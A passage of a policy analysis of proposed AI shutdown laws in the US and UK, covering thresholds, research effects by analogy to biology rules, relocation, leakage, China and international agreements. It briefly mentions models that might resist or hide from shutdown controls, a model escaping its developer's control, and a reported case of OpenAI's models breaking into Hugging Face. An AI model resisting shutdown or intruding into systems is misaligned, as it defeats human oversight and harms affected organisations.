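Training a model with 10^26 operations, the FRONTIER Act's threshold, would cost about $235 million at the median chip rental price in August 2026. A university laboratory that ran 100 Nvidia H100 chips all year would spend about $3 million and complete about 1.3 × 10^24 operations. At that rate, it would take almost 80 years to reach the threshold. Even if the price of computing halved every two years, it would take more than 12 years for the laboratory's yearly budget to cover 10^26 operations.

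The examples below are invented, but the thresholds are those of the two bills.

| Example | AI Kill Switch Act | FRONTIER Act, section 8 |
|---|---|---|
| A start-up spends $20 million on computing to train its own model and earns $30 million a year | Not covered: too little computing and revenue | Not covered: about 9 × 10^24 operations |
| A university laboratory trains a model on 100 chips for a year | Not covered: too little computing, and academic use is exempt | Not covered: about 1.3 × 10^24 operations |
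| A company adapts a published model that took 2 × 10^26 operations to train, and earns $40 million a year from it | Not covered: too little revenue | Unclear |
| A large developer trains a model with 5 × 10^26 operations and earns $20 billion a year | Covered | Covered |

The FRONTIER Act doesn't make clear whether an organisation that adapts someone else's model is a "frontier developer". Whether a model is a frontier model depends on the computing used for "the original training run" as well as for later changes. On one reading, the original run counts even if another company paid for it, so a university laboratory that spent $10,000 adapting a large published model would have produced a frontier model and might be a frontier developer itself. On a narrower reading, which makes more sense, only an organisation that itself used enough computing to meet the bill's threshold is a frontier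 developer. SB 1047 solved a similar problem by exempting cheap modifications.

The bill also sets no minimum revenue for frontier developers. Scott Franklin, one of its sponsors, said in a statement from the Office of Rep. Obernolte that the bill ties coverage to "substantial AI research and development investments". That is true of the audits, which apply only to developers that have spent at least $1 billion on AI over three years and had more than $50 million in revenue. But the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, notes that every frontier developer, whatever its size, would have to publish a report on each new frontier model and report serious safety incidents. Section 8 also applies to all frontier developers, so a start-up that had raised enough to train a model above the threshold could receive an order before it had earned anything.

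The AI Kill Switch Act would spare that start-up, because it covers only companies with $500 million in revenue from the technology. An interviewee in TechTarget called that threshold "very, very high" and said it should reassure companies that merely use AI. But when updating the Act's definitions, the Secretary must consider both the burden on small businesses and the need to cover organisations whose work could advance AI in areas such as cyber and biological weapons. A future Secretary could cite that need to extend the Act to smaller companies. The exemption for purely academic, personal or non-commercial use is more secure, because the Secretary cannot remove it by changing the definitions.

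Under the FRONTIER Act, officials can raise the thresholds but not lower them, and they must consider raising them at least every two years. This partly addresses Andreessen Horowitz's objection to California's bill that a fixed threshold covers more companies as models grow. The firm cited an estimate that training compute was growing 4.1-fold each year. At that rate, a developer would go from 10^25 operations to 10^26 in about 20 months. But the estimate came from a list of notable models, and few small companies can increase their spending that quickly. Preventing officials from lowering the thresholds protects small developers, but it also prevents officials from extending the law to a small model that turns out to be dangerous.

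So the bills would rarely cover small developers and universities directly, except perhaps those that adapt large published models. Many more of them could lose access to a model because of an order against the company that made it.

### Models built on a suspended model

By default, an order under section 8 also covers modified versions of the suspended model, so that a developer cannot make a small change and release it under another name. Modified versions include those made by fine-tuning the suspended model (training it further for a particular task) or merging it with another model.

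How this would affect a customer depends on where the modified model runs. If a legal software company fine-tuned a model through the developer's service, the modified version would be on the developer's servers, so the developer would have to turn it off. If the company instead downloaded an open-weight model and fine-tuned it on its own machines, it would probably not be bound, because it would not be acting in concert with the developer. It is less clear whether a company that ran its own copy but paid the developer for technical support would be bound.

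The rule is narrower for models trained on a suspended model's answers, a common way to make a smaller and cheaper model. It applies only if they rely substantially on the suspended model and were developed after the developer received the order. If the Commerce Department suspended a model on 1 March, a small model trained on its answers in January could stay in use, but a similar model that the developer began to train in April would be suspended. The bill leaves unclear what happens to a model that is half finished on 1 March.

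Suspending a model would therefore not suspend everything built on it. Still, a researcher who isn't sure whether a project counts as acting in concert with the developer has good reason to stop. Given the penalties, few universities would let a laboratory risk a violation. The Secretary could reduce that uncertainty by stating in the order which modified models may stay in use.

### What research restrictions did in biology

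Economists have measured what happened when the US government limited federal funding for research on human embryonic stem cells, which can develop into any type of cell in the body. In August 2001, President George W. Bush allowed federal funding for research on existing stem cell lines but not new ones. Scientists could still use private or state money for either. Although this was the first federal funding for such research, many scientists had expected better terms.

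Furman, Murray and Stern (2012), in *Growing Stem Cells*, counted the later papers, from the United States and abroad, that cited 16 important papers on embryonic stem cells. They did the same for 51 papers on RNA interference, a way of switching genes off that American scientists had also pioneered in 1998. The policy did not affect RNA interference research, so they could use it to estimate how American stem cell research would have developed without the policy.

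Relative to other countries, American output was about 59 per cent lower than expected in 2002 and 2003, and 29 per cent lower on average from 2004 to 2007. By 2007 the difference was no longer statistically significant. Because the comparison is with other countries, it does not show how much of the missing work moved abroad and how much was never done.

Furman and colleagues also found a 51 per cent fall in 2001, most of which came before Bush announced the policy. They attribute it to uncertainty after the 2000 election, when the new administration put funding applications on hold. Papers take six months to a year to appear, however, so those from early 2001 mostly reported work done before the election was settled, and part of the fall may have had another cause. When they compared research on embryonic stem cells with research on other stem cells, they found a clear American decline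 only in 2002 and 2003. They consider that comparison less reliable, because scientists could easily switch between the two.

The richest institutions coped best. Output fell by about 33 per cent on average at the 25 leading American universities and by 46 per cent at other institutions, which had not fully recovered by 2007. Harvard founded a stem cell institute in 2004, raised about $50 million from donors by 2006, and kept the restricted work in separate laboratories. The number of papers that Americans wrote with foreign colleagues fell in 2001 but not afterwards, while the number by Americans alone fell further.

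The stem cell policy applied every day for years, while a shutdown order might never be issued, so the study probably overstates the effect of an unused power. But an order that lasted for years could do more damage than the stem cell policy did, because scientists could avoid that policy by using private money, and private money would not exempt a company from a shutdown order. The uneven recovery is the more useful warning for AI, because a large developer can pay lawyers to work out what the law allows, while a small laboratory may choose another subject.

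Rules on dangerous pathogens are more like a shutdown duty. After the September 2001 attacks and the anthrax letters that followed, Congress passed laws in 2001 and 2002 controlling who could handle "select agents" such as anthrax and the Ebola virus. *Pathogen Security* recounts a warning from the scientists Arturo Casadevall and David Relman that such policies might hinder research on countermeasures and leave society more vulnerable. Opponents of shutdown laws could make the same argument about AI safety research.

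Dias, Casman and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University tested this by comparing papers on anthrax and Ebola with papers on *Klebsiella pneumoniae*, a bacterium that the laws did not cover. CIDRAP's *News Scan* (2010) reports how many papers scientists published per million dollars of American funding.

| | Papers per $1 million before 2002 | After 2002 | Rise in cost per paper | Rise compared with *Klebsiella* |
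|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthrax | 17 | 3 | 5.7 times | 3.7 times |
| Ebola | 14 | 6 | 2.3 times | 1.5 times |
| *Klebsiella* | 26 | 17 | 1.5 times | – |

The last column is the fairest measure, because research on *Klebsiella* also became more expensive. Even that column may overstate the laws' effect. The government put far more money into research on biological weapons after the anthrax letters, and some of it paid for buildings and equipment that did not lead to papers right away. CIDRAP notes that the researchers could not match particular grants to particular papers.

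Scientists published more papers on both Ebola and anthrax each year after 2002. More new authors entered the field, though authors also left it faster. Collaboration with foreign scientists grew for Ebola but shrank for anthrax studies that did not use live, virulent bacteria. Research became more expensive but continued, and the extra funding probably helped. Developers with a shutdown duty would also have continuing costs, but they would run controls on their own servers and would not need secure laboratories for deadly microbes.

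The American funding pause of 2014 to 2017 is the closest of the three cases to an emergency order. On 17 October 2014 the government stopped funding experiments that could make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous to mammals or more transmissible among them. NIH, the government's main funder of medical research, also asked scientists with existing grants to pause voluntarily. Its *Funding Pause for Certain Types of Gain-of-Function Research Projects* allowed exceptions for work urgently needed to protect public health or national security.

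HHS, the US health department, said NIH had initially identified 18 projects that the pause might affect, and warned that the number could change. Those projects were a small share of research on these viruses, but the count excludes any scientists who decided not to apply for a grant. It also doesn't measure how many papers went unwritten or whether any work moved abroad, so this case is weaker evidence on output than the other two.

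The boundaries of the pause were hard to judge. The Congressional Research Service's *A Federal Pause in Potentially Risky Influenza Research* described it as covering projects meant to make a virus more dangerous. NIH used a broader test that also covered research scientists could reasonably expect to have that effect. Only the NIH test could cover a scientist who wanted to make a vaccine but knew that one step might strengthen the virus. NIH wrote to the scientists in charge of the 18 projects and asked them to assess whether the pause applied to their work.

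An order under the FRONTIER Act would name the models it covered, so fewer people would have to guess whether it applied to them. It would also end after 45 or 90 days unless the Commerce Department issued a further order, whereas the pause on virus research lasted three years. The virus case is a better guide to what might happen if officials kept renewing an order or suspended a whole type of AI research.

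### Could safety research gain?

Shutdown laws could also encourage research. A company that must be able to stop its models has a reason to study whether they would resist or hide from its controls. The AI Kill Switch Act would also make companies preserve records that could help investigators work out what had gone wrong. CISA, which would run the scheme, would publish voluntary standards for shutting systems down.

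The FRONTIER Act would protect some research more directly. Giving outsiders a model mainly for evaluation does not count as deployment, so an order that suspended only deployment would not shut out safety testers. The Secretary could also limit an order to particular people or purposes and let the developer's own researchers keep working on the fault. The June order, by contrast, barred Anthropic's foreign employees from the suspended models.

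There is little evidence that any of this would produce more safety research. TechTarget reports that some companies already put terms resembling a kill switch in their contracts with AI suppliers. These companies will pay for a switch that works, but they have no particular reason to fund research that everyone can read.

The growth in papers on anthrax and Ebola is the best evidence that a field can expand under stricter rules, but that research received a lot of new government money. The AI Kill Switch Act offers none, and the FRONTIER Act's sponsors dropped the research and development provisions that were in the longer draft.

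The bills could also discourage companies from looking for problems. The AI Kill Switch Act gives a company 15 days to report an incident after becoming aware of it. Structured tests are exempt, but a company that closely monitors its models in everyday use will find more incidents to report than one that doesn't. Section 8 of the FRONTIER Act has no exemption for tests, so a developer's own worrying results could become the basis for an order. The largest developers could not easily avoid this by testing less, because the bill would also make them hire independent verifiers, but it would not require smaller frontier developers to do so.

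Some provisions of the AI Kill Switch Act reward openness. When setting a fine, the Secretary must consider whether the company acted in good faith and disclosed the violation voluntarily. The public could not use freedom of information laws to obtain confidential material that a company submits. An order must be proportionate to the incident, and the company can appeal to the Secretary and ask a federal appeals court to review it within 60 days. But the bill does not suspend an order when a company goes to court, so an honest company could lose its model for as long as the review takes.

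## Would AI development move to other countries?

Opponents of shutdown laws often warn that AI development will "go abroad", which could mean three things. A company that finds the law too risky could move its laboratories, data centres or headquarters to another country. It could stay where it is but withhold its products from the country with the law. Or it could carry on as before and lose ground to foreign rivals not subject to such a law.

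Specialists use the term "regulatory flight" for two of these outcomes. *To Build or Not to Build?* (2026), which examines why organisations abandon AI systems, uses it for choosing not to develop a technology in a strict region. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025), a study of British AI policy, uses it for companies that leave the British market. When a laboratory moves away, the country loses jobs and tax revenue but can still buy the models. Hospitals, banks and programmers have to use something worse if the country loses access to a model, though it may keep the jobs. *From Turing to Tomorrow* argues that most of AI's economic value may go to its users, because competition holds down the prices developers can charge. If so, Britain would lose more if companies withheld their products than if laboratories left.

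### Laws that follow the customer

Sobel's proposed "last-resort" clause would give British ministers power over data centres and the systems that run from them, so its effect depends partly on location. The clause takes its definition of a data centre from Britain's network security regulations. A developer could presumably put its servers outside that power by serving British customers from Dublin.

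A law that depends on market access is harder to escape by moving abroad. The EU's AI Act applies to any provider that puts a general-purpose model on the European market, wherever it is based. *Red Teaming AI Policy* (2025), which catalogues ways of avoiding the Act, points to a passage that extends it to foreign providers whose systems' output is "intended to be used in the Union", with the stated purpose of preventing circumvention. A company that moved from Paris to Singapore would still have to comply or give up its European customers.

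The AI Kill Switch Act works in a similar way. Its coverage depends on a developer's revenue and whether it offers a model to third parties, so it would probably still cover a San Francisco developer that moved to Toronto and kept its American customers. But market-access laws cannot easily stop what a company does abroad before it sells anything. An American order to halt training would have little effect on a company with no staff, servers or customers in the United States.

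Fear of a shutdown order is also a poor reason to withhold a product. Suppose a developer sells $2 billion of AI services a year in Britain and earns $700 million of profit on them. If each year brings a 5 per cent chance of a 45-day order, after which the developer would lose a further 5 per cent of a year's revenue, the expected loss is about $17 million a year, far less than the $700 million it would give up by withholding its services. Withholding makes more sense in a small market, or when a law imposes heavy permanent duties or fines based on worldwide sales, as the AI Act does. *From Turing to Tomorrow* therefore argues that companies are more likely to adopt European rules everywhere than British ones, and recommends that Britain build on developers' existing commitments.

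### How easily a developer can move

The model is the easiest thing to move. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes, and a connection of ten gigabits a second could copy it in less than half an hour. A company that already had spare servers in another country could start serving customers from there almost at once. But an order addressed to the company itself would apply to the copy too.

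Researchers can also move, though they need visas and many have families, and a laboratory loses much of its value if only half the team goes. The big developers already have offices in several countries, so they could expand one and shrink another without announcing that they were leaving. That kind of relocation would be hard to see in company registrations but easier to see in job advertisements.

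Chips are portable, but the US government restricts their export. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) quotes a 2024 finding that chip smuggling "is already happening today", but a listed American company can hardly equip a large laboratory with smuggled chips. The chips also need a building, cooling and a lot of electricity. The Stargate project alone planned $500 billion of data centres in the United States over four years. Nobody can move a finished data centre, and building a replacement takes much longer than 135 days, which is how long a developer could be under orders before the first renewal under the FRONTIER Act.

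A shutdown law is therefore most likely to affect where companies build their next data centre. Electricity may matter more to that decision than the law. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) quotes a 2025 submission to the White House in which Anthropic warned that American developers might have to relocate overseas if the United States did not supply enough energy. Anthropic added that authoritarian governments were already courting American AI companies.

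Developers would also have little choice of where to move, because only a few countries have the computing infrastructure, energy and technical talent to develop frontier AI, according to *The Open-Weight Paradox*. A developer considering a move would have to weigh the risk of a rare American shutdown order against the legal and political risks in the other country. The European Union and China already have the power to restrict models.

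### Leakage

Economists mostly study leakage, the share of a restricted activity that continues elsewhere, in the context of carbon emissions. If a tax closes a German steelworks and a Turkish one makes 40 per cent of the missing steel, leakage is 40 per cent. But emissions may fall by less than 60 per cent, because the Turkish works may burn dirtier fuel.

The same reasoning applies to dangerous AI work. Call the leaked share L, and let r be the risk of the work in its new place divided by its risk in the old one. The law then reduces the risk from the work it stopped by

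1 − L × r

Suppose the work becomes one and a half times as risky when it moves, perhaps because the new country has weaker security and no testing institute. If 40 per cent of it continues there, the remaining risk is 0.4 × 1.5, or 60 per cent of the original, so the law has cut the risk by 40 per cent. If 80 per cent continues, the remaining risk is 120 per cent of the original, so the law has increased the risk by 20 per cent. The law leaves risk unchanged when L = 1/r, where L is the share of work that continues abroad and r is how risky that work is relative to before the move. Here, that share is about 67 per cent.

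| Share that continues elsewhere (L) | Half as risky there (r = 0.5) | Equally risky (r = 1) | 1.5 times as risky (r = 1.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | Risk falls 90% | Risk falls 80% | Risk falls 70% |
| 40% | Risk falls 80% | Risk falls 60% | Risk falls 40% |
| 80% | Risk falls 60% | Risk falls 20% | Risk rises 20% |

Business can move to a rival without the danger moving too, though the two are easy to confuse. If the government suspends a model that helps people write cyber weapons, and every customer switches to a rival that refuses such requests, all of the business continues (L is 100 per cent) but almost none of the danger does (r is close to zero). When customers moved from Anthropic's suspended models to other companies' models in June 2026, the effect on safety depended on how much those other models would help an attacker, which traffic figures don't show.

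The formula also leaves out time, which matters a lot for a temporary order. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) presents a mathematical model of what happens when companies keep a dangerous AI model's parameters private. Each group finds a substitute after a random delay, and withholding the parameters delays only those who have not yet found one. In the baseline case, sophisticated attackers such as state agencies take a little over a year on average to find a substitute, and ordinary defenders take almost a year and a half. On those assumptions, a sophisticated attacker has an 11 per cent chance of finding a substitute within 45 days, 30 per cent within 135 days and 61 per cent within a year.

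Commey chose the rates to explore the model and did not measure them. If they are roughly right, leakage would weaken a short order only slightly but a long one a lot. In the model, long orders are a concern even when r is only 1, because defenders find substitutes more slowly than attackers. After a year, about half of the defenders would still have no substitute, compared with 39 per cent of the attackers. Opportunistic criminals, who have few other routes to a powerful model, would lose the most. A restriction can therefore work well against amateurs while handicapping defenders against a foreign intelligence service.

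### What happened to Bitcoin mining

China's ban on Bitcoin mining is among the most extreme cases of leakage. Miners run computers that compete to guess a number, and the winner adds the next batch of transactions to Bitcoin's public ledger and receives new coins. The hash rate is the total number of guesses these computers make each second. In May 2021 the Chinese government announced a crackdown, and provinces began ordering miners to switch off.

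The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance, a research group that tracks the industry, estimated that China's share of the world's hash rate fell from 44 per cent in May to zero in July. The worldwide rate roughly halved between its May peak and early July, but returned to its old level around the end of the year. The American share rose from about 17 per cent in April to 35 per cent in August, and Kazakhstan's rose from 8 to 18 per cent.

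China's share had risen from zero to about 22 per cent by September, and the Cambridge researchers concluded that many miners were operating in secret. They locate miners partly by internet addresses, which people can disguise, so some of the machines that disappeared from the data in July had probably kept running.

Leakage seems to have been close to complete within about seven months, though Bitcoin's record price that November would have attracted new machines anyway. The mining also became dirtier when it moved, because miners lost access to Chinese hydropower. *Revisiting Bitcoin's carbon footprint* (de Vries et al., 2022) estimates that renewable sources supplied about 42 per cent of miners' electricity in 2020 but only 25 per cent in August 2021. Emissions per unit of electricity rose by about 17 per cent, which put r above 1 for carbon.

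A frontier AI developer could not have done what the miners did. A mining machine is about the size of a shoebox and works wherever there is cheap power and an internet connection. Miners have no customers to keep and need few skilled staff. Bitcoin also issues new coins on a fixed schedule, so when the Chinese machines shut down, the remaining ones earned more, and miners elsewhere had an immediate reason to expand. China's ban was also permanent, while most shutdown orders would cover one model for a limited time.

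Issuing digital coins is easier to move abroad than mining them. Start-ups can raise money by selling new digital tokens in what are called initial coin offerings. In July 2017 the US Securities and Exchange Commission reported that one project's tokens counted as securities, which implied that many others did too. *Regulatory Migration to Europe* (Sharma, Bhatt and Giri, 2026) used data for eight world regions from 2014 to 2021 and found that, after the report, Europe gained about 14 more offerings a month than other regions did.

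The study doesn't claim to prove that the American report caused this. China and South Korea both banned coin offerings in September 2017, two months after the report, and an obvious alternative explanation is that some of their issuers went to Europe too. The study also looks at where a company registered before it considers where the staff worked, so a start-up could "move" to Switzerland by filing paperwork. AI developers could move their headquarters the same way, but they would gain little if the law applied wherever their customers were.

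### Factories and environmental rules

Economists have studied for decades whether strict environmental rules drive factories abroad, and most have found smaller effects than opponents of the rules predicted. Antoine Dechezleprêtre and Misato Sato reviewed the research in *The Impacts of Environmental Regulations on Competitiveness* (2017) and concluded that such rules reduce trade, jobs and investment in the short run, mainly in heavily polluting industries. But these effects were small compared with other influences on where companies produce, such as wages, transport and closeness to customers.

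Some effects are much larger than the average. In *Unmasking the Pollution Haven Effect* (2008), Arik Levinson and Scott Taylor studied American trade with Canada and Mexico between 1977 and 1986. They attributed more than half the growth in trade volume for the 20 hardest-hit industries to pollution costs. In *US Environmental Regulation and FDI* (2010), Rema Hanna found that American multinationals subject to stricter clean-air rules increased their foreign output by about 9 per cent, though most of them made much less abroad than at home.

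Josh Ederington, Arik Levinson and Jenny Minier explained why the average is so low in *Footloose and Pollution-Free* (2005). The industries that spend the most on controlling pollution also tend to be the hardest to move. Cement, for example, is heavy, and a cement works has to be near its quarry and its customers. Frontier AI data centres are just as hard to move, but unlike cement, AI can be delivered across borders at almost no cost. A developer might therefore build abroad and keep selling at home, as long as the law allowed it.

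Environmental rules add to a factory's costs every day, so they are more like a shutdown duty than a shutdown order. This research suggests that a duty costing a large developer well under 1 per cent of revenue would cause very little relocation.

### California after SB 53

California has tested part of the prediction. In 2024, Andreessen Horowitz and Y Combinator warned that SB 1047 would drive companies out of the state. Governor Newsom vetoed the bill, but in September 2025 he signed SB 53. Since 1 January 2026, that law has required frontier developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents.

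When Newsom signed the law, his office said that 32 of the world's 50 leading private AI companies were in California, citing a *Forbes* list. Investors showed no sign of leaving. OpenAI, Anthropic and Waymo, all in the San Francisco area, together raised about $168 billion in the first three months of 2026, according to Crunchbase, which tracks start-up funding. That was more than half of the venture capital invested worldwide that quarter. Anthropic still had its headquarters in San Francisco when it went public in November.

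This counts against the broad claim that any safety law for frontier AI drives AI companies out of a state. It is weaker evidence about shutdown laws, because SB 53 imposes no shutdown duty and creates no power to suspend a model. A few very large deals can also hide the departure of many small companies, although SB 53 barely affects small companies. A developer that moved to Texas would probably still have to comply with SB 53 if it kept selling in California, so the law gave developers little reason to leave.

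### Delayed and withheld models

There is much better evidence on withheld products than on relocation. *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK*, a paper from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a British research organisation, examines 375 language model releases by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic between June 2018 and May 2026. It reports that, compared with the United States, the companies delayed or withheld 11 per cent of them in the EU and 7 per cent in the UK.

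That comes to 68 cases, counting the EU and the UK separately. The researchers used public sources to work out the most likely reason for each, and tentatively blamed regulation for 56. In nine cases the main cause was something else, such as a shortage of computing or poor support for European languages. Companies have an interest in blaming regulators for a late product, so 56 may be somewhat too high. But the study could not count products that a company never announced anywhere because of European rules.

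| | EU | UK |
|---|---|---|
| Releases delayed or withheld, all four companies | 11% | 7% |
| Releases delayed or withheld, Meta | about 26% | about 15% |
| Longest wait for the best model of the time | 71 days (web version of Claude 3 Opus) | None |
| Public models delayed or withheld, January–May 2026 | None | None |

The main obstacle was data protection law, especially its application to training on personal data. Models that handle images, sound or live video had more trouble than those that handle text. GovAI found no strong evidence that the AI Act had delayed anything. But the Act's rules for general-purpose models had applied for only ten months of the period, and the Commission could not yet enforce them. The researchers cautioned that enforcement could create barriers later (Figueiredo, 2026, *GDPR — not AI Act — delayed release of frontier AI in Europe*).

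The EU and the UK have similar data protection laws, because Britain kept the EU's when it left, but delays were longer in the EU. GovAI attributes this to more aggressive enforcement and slower guidance on how the law applied to language models. With a shutdown law, too, how regulators use the power and how soon they explain it can matter as much as the wording. Delays became rarer over time, perhaps because regulators had answered the main questions, or because the companies had hired enough lawyers and wanted the sales.

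In Markeviciute's *Data protection rules slow LLM rollout in Europe, study says*, John Lidiard, one of the researchers, says policymakers should take delays into account when they design AI rules. Smith goes further and cites the British figure as proof that regulation "is already delaying" access to frontier models. But the study found no delay to any public model in the first five months of 2026, so it doesn't show that regulation is delaying access now. The next interruption came from a US export order on Anthropic's models, which cut off Europeans along with everyone else. GovAI suggests that American national security policy may now be a greater barrier to European access than European regulation.

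A shutdown law would give companies less reason to delay releases than data protection law does. A company that trains on personal data may break the law on the day it launches a product in Europe, so delaying the launch protects it. A shutdown order would depend on a later emergency, which a company could not prevent by waiting two months to launch in Britain.

### Britain's case against a kill switch

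The British government made a leakage argument when it rejected the last-resort clause. On 11 September 2026 the Cabinet Office, which leads the government's work on AI safety, said that Britain "cannot simply turn AI off" (Lloyd, 2026, *UK Government rejects call for ‘kill switch’*). According to Slashdot, a spokesperson told the BBC that blocking models in the UK "would not prevent them being developed or misused elsewhere". Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who has long warned about AI's dangers, agreed that an emergency switch would do little to protect people in Britain. He expected the decisive systems to come from the United States.

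The government is right about one kind of danger. Most frontier models run on American servers and belong to American companies. If one of them escaped its developer's control, or helped a terrorist in another country make a weapon, blocking access in Britain would do almost nothing to reduce the harm, so L in the formula would be close to 100 per cent.

But the clause's supporters were mostly worried about a different danger. Lord Clement-Jones wanted to halt a runaway system "before it can compromise our critical national infrastructure", according to a BBC quotation repeated in ITPro's *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security*. Sobel made the same case for his amendment in an article for PoliticsHome, after OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face. If attackers rented servers in Slough and used an open-weight model to attack hospitals in Leeds, shutting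 down those servers would stop the part of the attack running on them, whatever anyone was developing in California. The attackers might find other servers, but the hospitals would gain hours or days to repair their systems.

Another reply is that a country may want to be able to turn off a water company's faulty AI system even if the same system keeps running in France. Britain may lack that power. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a think tank, found in September 2025 that the government "does not have the necessary powers to intervene in a crisis", Whittaker reports in *Preparing for AI Emergencies*.

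Mark Boost, who runs the British cloud company Civo, accepted the switch as a necessary safeguard but told ITPro that it solved only half the problem. He argued that foreign governments and companies already have "an effective kill switch" over British infrastructure because Britain relies on their technology. He wanted the government to buy from British companies, which would benefit Civo, but the Fable order in June had shown that the dependence was real. In a survey by Proton, a Swiss company that sells alternatives to American online services, 74 per cent of respondents worried about losing access to services in this way.

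The government's other proposals that autumn don't fit its argument very well. On 4 September, a week before the refusal, ministers had proposed vendor-related directions that could stop Britain's essential services from using a product still available elsewhere. In October Narayan told the Commons that when an AI agent causes a serious incident, the government must be able to find out quickly what has gone wrong and "contain the risks". To contain them, it may well have to turn something off.

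Ministers may have had economic reasons that the Cabinet Office didn't mention. *From Turing to Tomorrow* suggests that the Labour government delayed its promised AI bill in 2024 partly for fear of losing investment from foreign companies that can easily move. Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, said he was dealing with companies that outspent "our entire British state" on innovation. Britain also depends on the developers' goodwill for early access to their models. Narayan described weeks of talks with the companies and the US government so that Britain's AI Security Institute, which has more than 100 technical specialists, could keep testing the most powerful models before release. A minister might reasonably hesitate to risk this access for a power that could rarely shut down American servers.

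None of this applies to the United States. An American order would apply to the companies that train most of the leading models and the people who run them, so far less of the dangerous work could continue beyond its reach. American opponents therefore argue instead that China would catch up.

### Would China overtake the United States?

The research organisation Epoch AI estimated in January 2026 that the best Chinese models had trailed the best American ones by an average of seven months since 2023. The American lead in hardware was larger. The United States had about 75 per cent of the computing power in Epoch's 2025 survey of AI supercomputers, and China had about 15 per cent. Science|Business' *State of AI 2025* described the United States as utterly dominant in private investment and supercomputing, but China as the leader in open models.

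A single shutdown order would use up only part of a seven-month lead. Stopping one American developer's training for 45 days would use up about a fifth of its lead, and stopping it for 135 days almost two-thirds. Its American competitors would lose none of theirs. An order that suspended only deployment would cost the company revenue but let it keep building its next model. China would take the lead only if the government halted training at all the leading American laboratories for more than half a year while Chinese developers carried on at the same pace.

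The real loss could be larger for two reasons. Developers increasingly use their models to build the next ones, so a delay now might set them back further than the same delay did in 2024. Customers who switch to a Chinese model during a shutdown also may not come back, and their spending would help pay for its developer's research. *The Open-Weight Paradox* predicts that demand will move to providers outside Western rules when governments severely restrict access and offer no alternative. But a shutdown might also slow Chinese developers if they learn partly by copying American models that would no longer be available.

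American companies have used the race with China to argue against many kinds of regulation. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* uses the term "Regulation Sacrifice" for the idea of winning first and dealing with the risks afterwards. It quotes a submission in which OpenAI warned of a Chinese Communist Party "determined to overtake us by 2030" and asked for relief from state laws. Google asked for the same relief. Anthropic's Dario Amodei told Congress that AI posed grave threats to national security, but he also argued that an American pause would hand power to adversaries. His objection to pausing AI development as a whole has much less force against a 45-day order on one faulty model.

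The article itself argues that AI capabilities spread too quickly for a lead to provide much security. If rivals can steal, copy or reproduce a model within months, racing without rules leaves both sides with dangerous models. China's seven-month lag supports the claim that capabilities spread quickly, but it doesn't settle whether a lead provides much security. Seven months could be long enough for a country to repair its software before an enemy can attack it with an equally good model. That is a reason to keep the lead, but also to be able to stop an American model that has itself become dangerous.

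Chinese developers also face shutdown powers. China's Interim Measures for generative AI services, in force since August 2023, let regulators order a company to correct a violation, and let them suspend the service if the company refuses or the case is serious. A company must pass a security assessment and register its algorithm before it offers the public a service that could influence opinion. Authorities can also block foreign services that break the rules. Under China's Cybersecurity Law, the State Council can restrict communications across a region during a major security incident.

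These powers are broader than anything in the American bills, with no threshold of deaths or damage, and Chinese courts rarely restrain the government. An investor who fears arbitrary shutdowns would not find China safer. But the measures exist largely to control what people can read, and they exempt research and services that companies don't offer to the public in mainland China, so they would not stop a Chinese laboratory from training a dangerous model for its own use. Officials may also be lenient with a company they consider a national champion. And Beijing could not recall a Chinese model after it was published, just as Washington could not recall an American one.

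China's leaders say they see the danger. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* quotes Xi Jinping telling the Politburo in April 2025 to master advanced chips and software, and to prepare for AI's "unprecedented risks and challenges". The article finds that Chinese officials, like American ones, tend to drop restraints that might slow them down. Each government can cite the other as its reason for not acting.

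### An agreement between countries

If the main objection to a shutdown law is that dangerous work will continue elsewhere, the natural remedy is for other countries to adopt similar laws. Suppose that when one country acts alone, 80 per cent of the work it stops moves abroad, where it is 1.5 times as risky. The total risk from the stopped work would then rise by 20 per cent. If an agreement with the likely destinations cut the share that moves to 20 per cent, the risk would instead fall by 70 per cent. The agreement wouldn't need many members, because so few countries can host frontier training.

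Sobel presented a separate bill on 8 September to ban the development of superintelligent AI. According to *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* (Figueiredo, 2026), he intended it as a first step towards international rules. The government declined to support the bill but was exploring narrower measures against risks to national security.

On 30 November Prime Minister Andy Burnham proposed his own agreement, the Manchester Compact, which Britain will pursue when it chairs the G20 group of large economies in 2027. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) lists four "guardrails": people should be able to tell when AI is going wrong and step in; developers should be open about risks and quick to report incidents; independent experts should be able to check how developers manage those risks; and AI should serve the public good and stay out of the hands of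 bad actors.

The first of these comes close to a shutdown duty, because stepping in could mean switching a system off. Burnham has not said whether it would oblige companies to keep a tested means of shutdown, or governments to use one. The AI Security Institute is due to publish more detailed standards before the next G20 meeting, in Miami. The G20 includes the United States and China, the two countries that matter most, but it works by consensus and cannot punish a member that ignores what it signed.

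Earlier agreements give some reason for hope. China and the United States both signed the Bletchley Declaration on AI risks in 2023, although China declined to sign its successor in Seoul six months later. *From Turing to Tomorrow* notes that the Chinese developer Zhipu AI did join Western companies in making voluntary safety commitments at Seoul, including a commitment not to develop or deploy a model if the company could not keep its risks tolerable. Zhipu, now called Z.ai, makes GLM, the model that gained users while Fable 5 was offline.

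A promise not to train or run a model is hard to check from outside, and a government that suspects others of cheating will not want to shut down its own developers. Narayan said in October that reducing the risks may increasingly depend on independent verification of what developers claim, and that Britain would explore how its expertise in hardware could help. As an easier first step, countries could agree to tell each other at once when they suspend a model and why, and to stop their own companies from hosting a model suspended elsewhere until their governments have looked at the evidence. Each government could still disagree with a suspension, but a developer could no longer escape one simply by switching to servers in another country.

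## What do emergency powers in other industries show?

Regulators of aircraft, food and financial markets have long had powers to halt activity at short notice. Their record shows how often officials use such powers and whether the threat of their use harms an industry. Frontier AI is too new to have produced evidence on either question.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

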